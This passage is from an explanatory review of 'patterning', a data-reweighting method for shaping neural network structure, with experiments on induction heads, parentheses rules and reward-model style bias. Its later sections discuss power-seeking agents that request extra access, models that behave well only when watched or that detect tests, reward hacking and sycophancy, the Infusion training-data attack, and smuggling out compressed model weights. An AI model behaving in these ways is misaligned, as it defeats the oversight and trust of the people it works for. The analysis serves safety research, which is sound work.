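Luo and colleagues used influence scores to choose examples but decided for themselves how to rewrite them. Patterning relies more on calculation. Researchers specify the change they want inside a network, and a formula gives each training example a new weight. Wang and Murfet introduced the method in January 2026 and presented it that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The plan's sixth claim, that researchers can start with the structure they want and find data that produces it, depends largely on whether patterning works.

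### Solving for the data

The method starts from the response matrix χ, whose entries are susceptibilities, the rates at which observables change as particular data gain weight. Here each row is an observable, often one per attention head, and each column is a kind of data or a single token. Let dh be a list of small changes in the weights of the data, and dμ the resulting changes in the posterior averages of the observables. Apart from a constant factor,

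dμ = χ · dh

To read a network, researchers measure χ. To write, they pick dμ and solve for dh. A training set has far more tokens than a network has heads, so many different changes to the data would have the same effect. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. One can find it in three steps:

1. Any part of dh that doesn't affect the observables only makes dh larger, so the smallest solution has no such part. It must therefore be a combination of the rows of χ, or dh = χᵀa for some list of numbers a.
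2. Substituting this into the first equation gives χχᵀa = dμ, so a = (χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ.
3. Therefore dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ.

If no row of χ is a linear combination of the others, the inverse in step 2 exists, and the matrix χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of χ, written χ†. Otherwise, the pseudoinverse still exists and gives the closest result the data can achieve. Wang and Murfet call dh = χ†dμ the fundamental equation of patterning.

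Suppose two heads respond to two kinds of data at these rates:

| | Repeated phrases | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 5 | 3 |
| Head B | 3 | 5 |

The formula gives the following changes for three different targets:

| Wanted change in A | Wanted change in B | Change in repeated phrases | Change in lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 | 0 | +0.3125 | −0.1875 |

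Moving the heads in opposite directions takes a change in the data four times as large as moving them together. The heads respond to the data in similar ways, so adding both kinds of data raises each head at a rate of 5 + 3 = 8. Adding one kind and removing the other moves them in opposite directions, each at a rate of only 5 − 3 = 2. These rates are the matrix's singular values, and the pseudoinverse divides by them. If the heads responded identically, the smaller value would be zero, and no reweighting of this data could change one head without the other.

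This matters in practice because the heads of real networks respond very similarly. In the 3-million-parameter language model, the first component of the response matrix accounts for 95.75% of the variation, the second for 2.24% and the fifth for 0.24%. Because these shares are roughly proportional to the squares of the singular values, a change of the same size takes about 6.5 times as much reweighting along the second component as along the first, and about 20 times as much along the fifth.

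Measurement errors also matter more for weakly coupled structures. If researchers estimated the two 3s in the example as 4s, an attempt to raise both heads would produce a change 11% too small, while an attempt to move them apart would produce one twice as large as intended. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) acknowledges that a good estimate of χ need not give a good estimate of its pseudoinverse. A standard correction, which adds a small constant before inverting, solves this in theory, but the paper doesn't test it.

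### Suppressing and strengthening the induction circuit

In the same small model, the second component links the induction circuit to repeated sequences in the text. When this component is the target, the formula changes each token's weight in proportion to its score on that component. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence have strongly negative scores. In one biology abstract, for example, these tokens were mostly the second and later appearances of rare technical terms.

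Wang and Murfet scored the tokens with the finished model and then trained new models from scratch. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1 in the loss, and tokens with scores below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens in between got intermediate weights, so a score of −1 meant a weight of 2.5 in the setting that used 4. They trained four models at each setting for about 20,000 steps. To save computation, they scored only enough text for about 4,000 steps and reused it.

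| Weight on repeated sequences | Induction heads | Second component's share of variation (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and more strongly | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier and more strongly, often three | 2.16% |

They identified induction heads with the standard score based on attention patterns, which doesn't rely on susceptibilities. The previous-token heads changed in much the same way.

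The results agree with the prediction, but the prediction was easy to get right. If repeated sequences don't count toward the loss, learning to continue them doesn't reduce it. The weights also didn't quite follow the formula, which would have lowered the weight on word endings while raising the weight on repeated sequences.

The intervention had side effects. At weight 0, the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. Wang and Murfet compared the loss of one model from each setting on the original data. The unaltered model had the lowest loss and the weight-0 model the highest, so even the models with more or stronger induction heads predicted ordinary text less well than the unaltered model did.

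The extra weight stayed constant for the whole run, although Lee and colleagues found that applying it too early can delay induction heads. Changing the weight during training might therefore work better. Wang and Murfet want to develop this online version, in which researchers adjust the data as structure emerges.

### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The other main experiment was an attempt to control which of two algorithms a network learns. The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which used attention patterns to predict how models would treat unfamiliar inputs. A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they nest correctly, as in "(())()". The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order.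 A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers are equal.

Accuracy on the excluded strings shows which rule a model has learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while a model that only compares counts accepts them and scores near 0.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so internal model selection should favour whichever has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for data that would change the two LLCs by different amounts. Their response matrix has a row for each rule and a column for each training string. When the two rows have the same norm, the formula changes each string's weight in proportion to the difference between that string's effects on the two LLCs.

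They measured these effects for 1,024 strings in 30 existing models. Then they averaged them over the three models that did best on the excluded strings and the three that did worst. Among the strings with the largest differences, they recognised two types:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))". More of these should raise the LLC of the nesting rule.
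- "Almost equal" strings have two too many parentheses of one kind. Reading from the left, closing parentheses are also in the majority at least as often as opening ones, as in ")())". More of these should raise the LLC of the equal-count rule.

For the second type, the most extreme strings were correctly nested and hard to interpret, so they used incorrect strings that were nearly as extreme. They wrote a program to generate about 18,300 almost nested strings and 19,000 almost equal ones. To make each new dataset, they removed some of the original incorrect strings at random and added several copies of the generated ones. They trained 100 models on each dataset, using ten random starting points and ten orderings of the data.

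| Training data | Mean accuracy on excluded strings | Effect on the LLC in existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 | Rose for the nesting rule, hardly changed for the equal-count rule |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 | Fell for both rules, much more for the nesting rule |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 models learned the equal-count rule. The almost equal strings had a weaker effect, and many models still learned the equal-count rule. Wang and Murfet suggest the effect was weaker because almost equal strings were already more common in the original data.

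This is the stronger of the two experiments. Both rules give the same answer on every string in all three datasets, yet changing the data affected how the models treated the excluded strings.

### The prediction that failed

Wang and Murfet expected the almost equal strings to raise the LLC of the equal-count rule, but the LLC fell in all the models they checked. The intervention still worked because the gap between the rules moved in favour of nesting, though for a reason they had not predicted.

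They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation. The change was large. In a random sample of 100,000 strings, about 0.5% are almost nested and 3.7% are almost equal. By their figures, these types made up roughly 37% and 70%, respectively, of the incorrect strings in the new datasets.

The expectation may also have been wrong from the start. Wang and Murfet selected strings by the difference between two effects, which can be large even when both effects are negative. Suppose that giving a string more weight lowers the LLC of the equal-count rule by 1 and that of the nesting rule by 3. The difference of 2 favours nesting, so they would select the string, and adding more strings like it would lower both LLCs, which is the pattern they found. Checking the signs of the original measurements would help distinguish these explanations.

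The method also assumes that susceptibilities measured around a finished network predict what happens when researchers apply the new weights from the first step of training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a posterior average around the current parameters and what a network does when training continues. A susceptibility could therefore be correct and yet predict the effects of retraining poorly.

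### Whether simpler changes would work as well

Neither main experiment included a simple hand-designed reweighting for comparison. For the induction circuit, a short program could find every token that completes a pair already seen in the same text and give those tokens a weight of 0, 2 or 4. If that had the same effect on the heads, computing the susceptibilities would have been extra work with no benefit.

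Someone who understood the two parentheses rules might also have thought of suitable strings without measuring anything. Both types of string have the smallest imbalance possible at an even length. An almost nested string has no fault until its last two characters, so a model has to count accurately to reject it. An almost equal string often has closing parentheses with nothing to match, so a model that checks the order can reject it easily. One might therefore guess that the first type encourages counting and the second encourages checking the order, though this is easier to see after the experiment.

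A developer who wanted the nesting rule could also add some of the excluded strings to the training data, with the correct label. The equal-count rule would then no longer fit the data. Wang and Murfet avoided this because they wanted to steer the models with data on which both rules agree. But they had used the excluded strings to find out which models followed which rule, so in this test the method depended on examples that a developer could have trained on instead.

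The paper includes two hand-designed interventions, which Wang and Murfet describe as sanity checks. They replaced long runs of spaces with single spaces to stunt the "spacing fin", the group of spaces and line breaks in the UMAP pictures, and the fin lost its shape. They then replaced about half of the closing curly brackets in the training data with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a similar fin formed for brackets. These experiments suggest that simple edits can be enough to shape a structure once researchers have noticed it and guessed what causes it.

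Wang and Murfet argue that filtering by hand may fail in harder cases, because one pattern can be spread over many different examples. A filter might miss some of them or damage other patterns. This is plausible, but testing it would require a pattern that people can't easily describe and a serious attempt to filter it by hand.

### The cost of scoring the data

Wang and Murfet measure compute in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one sample. Training the small language model took about 15 million forward passes. Measuring susceptibilities at a single checkpoint for a UMAP picture took 40 million, about three times as many as training. The induction experiment took 7.7 billion, about 500 times as many as training, because it needed a score for every token in a large amount of training text.

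They expect measurement to take less computation relative to training as models grow. When developers use computing power efficiently, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters also trains on about 1,000 times as much data, so training takes a million times as much computation. Measuring a fixed number of samples on a fixed number of components takes only 1,000 times as much. The single-checkpoint measurement would then fall from about three times the computation used in training to about 0.3% of it.

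The same argument doesn't apply to the induction experiment if the larger model also needs a weight for every token, because the number of tokens to score would grow with the training data. Scoring them would still take about 500 times as much compute as training. Wang and Murfet propose, but haven't tested, several ways to avoid this, such as training a second model to predict susceptibilities from the text, or reweighting the data only during short, critical periods.

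### Debiasing a larger reward model

Fine-tuning uses much less data, so it is practical to score every example. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues, now at Resolution, applied patterning to a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to give better ones. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and often learns to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers.

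RM-Bench, a test for this bias, pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in various styles. The correct answer is longer or has more formatting in Easy pairs, the incorrect answer is longer or has more formatting in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. Wang and colleagues used the loss on each set as an observable. They aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, so they computed a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model.

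| Percentage correct, average of five runs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2, a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning with 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Patterning with 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished model without retraining it, has gained up to 13.2 points on a different model. The patterned model was less biased but not more accurate overall, since it lost almost as much on Easy pairs as it gained on Hard ones. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

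One severe side effect appeared on RM-Bench questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A good reward model should prefer an answer to a refusal on these questions, but accuracy on the Easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The formula had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights. The researchers implemented negative weights by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, so the model was trained to prefer the refusal in those pairs.

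When they reset these weights to 1, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard pairs remained. They also tried 15 observables, one for each combination of subject and difficulty, which reduced the fall to 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more. A practical advantage of the method is that each weight belongs to a particular training pair, which researchers can inspect.

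This study also has the comparison that the earlier paper lacked. In a single run, Wang and colleagues weighted pairs only by the difference in length between the two answers:

| Percentage correct, single run | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning with 3 observables | 74.0 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length rule | 46.3 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length rule was much too strong, but the researchers acknowledge that they hadn't tuned it, whereas they chose the patterning target from a range of options. If its effects scaled in proportion to its strength, a length rule about 40% as strong would match patterning on Hard pairs. It would lose about 17 points on Easy pairs, compared with 14 for patterning, and about 4 on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.5. On this rough estimate, patterning is better than the length rule, but by much less than the table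 suggests.

Comparing patterning with gradient similarity would also be useful. The sampler's pull towards the trained weights was very strong (γ = 50,000, with nβ = 300). According to the formula from Ji and colleagues, the loss strongly affects the draws only in directions with curvature above about 170. If there are few such directions, the draws are mostly random noise around the trained weights. The covariance between two losses then depends mainly on how similar their gradients are, which researchers can calculate without a sampler.

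The intervention was again far too large for the linear approximation. Taken literally, the formula predicted that the loss on Hard pairs would fall by about 2, but a model that gives both answers a 50% chance has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues say that the theory gives only the direction of the change in the data. They found by experiment that this direction still helps at such a strength.

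Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPU-hours, and each new target needs another training run. However, the weights can be reused in other models. Those from the 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6) in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If weights from small models work in much larger ones of the same family, the computation needed to score the data will matter less.

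The observables in this study are losses on a benchmark, so the researchers targeted a behaviour rather than a circuit or an algorithm. They argue that averaging these losses over the posterior also captures how the model computes its scores, but they didn't check whether its internal mechanism had changed. As in the earlier experiments, they set the weights once, before retraining, so the online version of patterning is still untested.

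## Whether control over structure would give aligned behaviour

Researchers have used patterning to change which rule a small transformer learns and how a reward model scores answers. Neither result settles the last of the plan's seven claims, which is that somebody knows which structures lead to aligned behaviour and that those structures still lead to it in deployment.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* lists several ways a model with low training loss can still act unsafely. The inputs may change after training, an attacker may find a prompt that triggers bad behaviour, or the reward may have measured the wrong thing. Control over structure could help with unfamiliar inputs and attacks, but it would do little about a wrong reward if developers chose the structure using the same mistaken idea of good behaviour.

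### The proposed uses

Wang and Murfet describe their proposed alignment uses in an appendix to the patterning paper and call all of them prospective.

One approach is to make unwanted solutions more complex. In reinforcement learning, the posterior can favour a simpler policy with higher regret, and Wang and Murfet suspect that several familiar alignment problems start this way. Gaining resources or control helps in so many environments that a general policy of seeking them may be simpler for a network to represent than the best policy for each task. A developer would look for training examples that raise the LLC of the power-seeking policy more than the LLC of the wanted policy, and give those examples more weight. Suppose an office agent has learned to ask for more access whenever it gets stuck. Training it on tasks where extra access sometimes helps and sometimes does damage would add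 exceptions to this rule, which should raise its LLC.

The value of this depends on what else the developer could do. Suppose that, after a million examples, an unwanted solution has the same loss as the wanted one and an LLC that is 10 lower. Its advantage in log odds is 10 × log 1,000,000, or about 138. Raising its LLC by 10 would cancel that. But if the developer could write examples that the wanted solution gets right and the unwanted one gets badly wrong, with a loss of 5 on each, 28 of them would also be enough. (The network might instead memorise the 28 exceptions and keep the unwanted rule for everything else, so this is an optimistic figure.)

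Raising the LLC is therefore most useful when nobody can write such examples, as with a model that behaves well whenever it might get caught. But the developer would need a copy of the unwanted solution to measure. For the parentheses task, Wang and Murfet identified their copies with a test on which the two rules give different answers. A developer could deliberately train a deceptive model, but would have to assume that accidental deception looks the same inside.

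Another proposal is to limit how strongly a model's components respond to certain patterns. Wang and Murfet's example for honesty is that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". Taken literally, this would be undesirable, because a model has to recognise deception to warn a user about a fraudulent email or follow the plot of a detective story.

A developer could also easily set the wrong target, because per-token susceptibilities are relative to average text. A head with no effect on deceptive text has a positive susceptibility, so aiming for zero would produce a head that affects deceptive text as much as average text. The covariance with the loss on deceptive text alone, without subtracting the average loss, would be a better target.

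More generally, Wang and Murfet want to write goals as constraints on posterior averages. For robustness, the constraint would be that the model's computations differ little between two kinds of data. If a model detects when it is being tested, for example, a developer might require its components to respond in the same way to test prompts and real conversations. But tests also differ from real conversations in harmless ways, such as topic and length, so the developer would have to decide which differences to allow.

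Averages can also hide rare behaviour. If a model lies on one prompt in 10,000, and the lie adds 5 to the loss on that prompt, the average loss rises by only 0.0005.

### Knowing which structure to want

Wang and Murfet accept that specifying the right structures is difficult, but think it may be easier than specifying good behaviour through training data alone. They suggest that researchers study misaligned models, record how their components respond to data, and turn the recurring responses into constraints. This method resembles antivirus software, and would likewise be weak against threats nobody has seen before.

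Even a known failure may be hard to recognise in another model. Ji and colleagues point out that geometric measurements alone cannot show which computation a change reflects. They also cite work on networks that matched brackets without the stack-like attention researchers expected, and other work on networks that carried information researchers could read but the networks did not use. A signature taken from one deceptive model could therefore miss one that deceives by a different mechanism. It could also flag a model that represents deception, perhaps to detect it, but never deceives anyone.

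The experiments so far have avoided most of this problem. In the parentheses task, the researchers knew both rules in advance. For the reward model, they had RM-Bench to measure the bias. Even then, there was more than one way to turn "remove the style bias" into numbers. Wang and colleagues report three:

| Target | Hard pairs | RewardBench 2 | Easy pairs, harmless requests that sound alarming |
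|---|---|---|---|
| 3 observables, main version | +14.2 | −1.4 | −44.1 |
| 3 observables, gentler version | +9.2 | −0.2 | −24.9 (single run) |
| 15 observables | +10.2 | −4.3 | −1.7 |

(The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.)

The theory doesn't determine which of these is best, so Wang and colleagues chose their targets by trial and error. This is reasonable for style, since a bad choice can be corrected with another training run and much of the damage shows up on the benchmarks. Trial and error would be a poor way to choose a target for deception if the model could recognise the benchmarks.

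### What changed in the reward model

The reward-model study is the most safety-relevant test of patterning so far. In open preference datasets, people prefer the longer of two answers 56–63% of the time, and reward models turn this mild preference into a strong link between length and reward. Wang and colleagues treat style bias as a litmus test, because developers who can't control something this simple have little reason to expect to control anything more important.

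A model that ignored style should be about equally accurate on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, so the difference between Easy and Hard accuracy is a rough measure of the bias. Some loss of accuracy on Easy pairs is therefore part of removing it. Patterning with three observables reduced the overall difference from 45.2 points to 17.0, but the effect varied a great deal between subjects:

| Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy, in points | Original data | 3 observables | 15 observables |
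|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 46.5 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
| Maths | 67.3 | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| Harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.6 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 21.4 | −36.9 | 9.9 |

With three observables, the bias disappeared in chat and barely changed in code. It reversed for harmless requests that sound alarming, so the model did much better when the right answer was the shorter or plainer one. With 15 observables, the bias no longer reversed, but most of the improvement in chat was lost.

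The two safety categories come closest to measuring aligned behaviour. They test whether the model prefers a refusal for 284 harmful requests and a real answer for 157 harmless ones. On the harmful requests, the original model was already right 97–99% of the time. Patterning with 15 observables changed that accuracy by less than a percentage point, while patterning with three observables lowered accuracy on Easy pairs to 92.8%.

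The best safety result was on harmless requests, where using 15 observables raised accuracy on the Hard pairs from 74.9% to 84.7% and barely changed accuracy on the Easy and Normal pairs. A long or well-formatted refusal had less influence on the model. The improvement is real but modest, and the researchers had included the loss on these same pairs in their target.

The weights are also some evidence that the method found more than length. The training set includes 8,304 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset that other researchers built to counter style bias. The formula's inputs did not include each pair's source, yet it gave these pairs more weight than average.

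The formula also gave less weight to pairs from Magpie Ultra, which often set a good answer against broken text. The susceptibilities indicated that these pairs generally helped the model, but more on Easy pairs than on Hard ones. A person filtering the data by hand would probably have kept them. With 15 observables, the formula reversed people's preferences in 18.1% of all training pairs, compared with 5.3% when it used three. Either change might help explain the lower score on RewardBench 2, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

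Wang and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the patterned reward model, so its effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown. As a next step, they suggest defining observables on the chatbot itself to target reward hacking directly. They expect reward hacking and sycophancy to be harder to target than style, because both are more entangled with signs of real quality. For instance, a model that agrees with its user is often right to do so.

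### Other ways to remove the bias

SteerRM, the method that suppresses formatting features in a finished reward model, gives almost the same result as patterning with 15 observables:

| Change in accuracy, in points | Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 15 observables | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM, main version | Tulu 3 8B | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

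The two methods were tested on different models, and this is the best result that SteerRM's main version achieved across six models. But SteerRM needs no training, only an existing sparse autoencoder for the model. Patterning, however, produces an ordinary model that runs without modification, and developers can aim the method at any bias that a benchmark measures.

The usual approach in industry is to collect better data. The developers of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, using both people and AI systems. Wang and colleagues reproduce their scores on RM-Bench:

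| Reward model | Preference pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 3 observables | About 75,000 | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Skywork's earlier Llama 3.1 8B | About 77,000 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |

With the new data, the Llama model improved by more than 20 points on every kind of pair. The Qwen model, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters as the patterned model, came within two points of it on Hard pairs and scored well above it on the others. Patterning can make a model rely less on length, but reweighting can't make up for existing data that contain too little about what makes a proof correct.

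The comparison is not entirely fair, because the V2 models had about 350 times as much preference data, which is expensive to collect. Developers could also apply patterning to a curated dataset. Patterning may still have flaws to correct there, because other researchers have found persistent biases, including towards length and sycophancy, in a group of five reward models, some of them from the V2 series.

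Changing the data takes fewer resources with tie training, which Moya and colleagues proposed in 2026. They add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature, such as length. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that this makes the learner less vulnerable to the feature without weakening what it learns about quality. But the developer has to know which feature is irrelevant.

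Wang and colleagues argue that patterning is more flexible because one can set its target without naming the feature. But the people who built RM-Bench had to know about length and formatting to vary them. With patterning, the person who writes the benchmark has to specify the bias, instead of the person who edits the data. That is useful when a good benchmark exists, but it doesn't help with a bias that nobody has thought of. For sycophancy, one might be able to contrast two datasets that differ in how sycophantic they are.

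The same kind of control can also do harm. Infusion, another method from 2026, uses EK-FAC influence scores to edit a small fraction of training documents so that a retrained model behaves in a chosen way. Its developers present it as an attack on the training data and found that the effect carries over to other architectures.

### The goals for 2025

At the start of 2025, Timaeus had more direct safety goals than removing style bias. It planned to finish two projects with the UK AI Security Institute by April. The first, "singular psychometrics", would test whether a model did well on an evaluation because it had memorised answers or because it had learned something general. The second would look for theoretical limits on how far a thief could compress stolen model weights.

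Compression matters here because a smaller file is easier to smuggle out. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. If a company's security limits uploads to one gigabyte a day, compression cuts the time a thief needs from 18 days to less than five. The compressibility study of October 2025 is relevant, but its theorem shows only that a code of a certain length exists. A security team would need to know that a thief could not find a much shorter one.

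Timaeus also described projects that aimed to predict how well a model's safety training would withstand jailbreaks, malicious fine-tuning and hidden triggers. If these projects succeeded, developers could take a measurement before release to estimate, for example, how many fine-tuning examples an attacker would need to undo the safety training.

It is less clear how far the psychometrics and robustness projects got. Carroll and colleagues studied very small transformers trained on regression, which moved from a general solution to a specialised one as their LLC rose. This illustrates the idea behind singular psychometrics. To apply the idea to a real evaluation, researchers would have to separate memorised answers from general ability in a model that has some of both.

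The more basic research went closer to plan. The first susceptibilities paper and the work on Turing machines both appeared in April 2025, about when Timaeus had said they would.

Scaling took longer than planned. Timaeus had aimed to reach models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. In a hiring notice with a January 2026 deadline, it still listed susceptibilities for models of up to 20 billion parameters as current research, along with using susceptibilities to detect misalignment. The notice also listed removing format bias from reward models as a near-term use of patterning, and a study that did this came out in September.

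That study also uses the largest models, one with 9 billion parameters for the susceptibilities and one with 27 billion for the retraining. Both are versions of Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024.

### Short timelines

In Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the founders say that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years. On that timescale, the most plausible use of patterning is in fine-tuning, where developers already make many changes for safety.

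The amount of computation need not rule this out. The 2,000 GPU-hours for the reward model would take 64 processors about 31 hours. For a model 100 times as large, with 100 times as many preference pairs, the same procedure would take about 20 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 10,000 processors. If developers scored the larger dataset with the 9-billion-parameter model and reused the weights, it would take about 20 hours on the same processors. (Both estimates assume that the computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of pairs.)

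Much therefore depends on whether weights from a small model work in a large one. They did for style bias within the Gemma family, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights reflect something about the data and not only about the model. The result is less reassuring for deception or power-seeking than for style, which small and large models pick up from the same pairs. If only the larger model is capable enough to learn a deceptive strategy, the small one has no such structure to measure, and its weights would give no information about how to prevent the larger model from learning that strategy.

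A company would have to adopt the method for it to affect a frontier model, because Resolution plans no large training runs. According to Resolution, no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train frontier models. Companies may also refuse to share their newest models with outside groups that lack strong security.

Resolution aims to move faster by having AI systems do much of the research. Patterning suits this fairly well because an AI system could repeatedly propose a target, compute the weights, retrain a small model and check the result. But it might find targets that improve the benchmark score without improving the model, which is hard to avoid when the benchmark also defines the target. Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming.

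Researchers could already run a more informative experiment by patterning a reward model against sycophancy, training a chatbot with it, and measuring the chatbot's behaviour on tests that were not used to choose the target. They could compare the result with those of tie training and of spending a similar amount of money on better data. If patterning failed, that would also be useful to know. Resolution is looking for evidence that alignment is hard, among other results, and it stays independent of the AI companies partly so that it would be freer to publicise such evidence.
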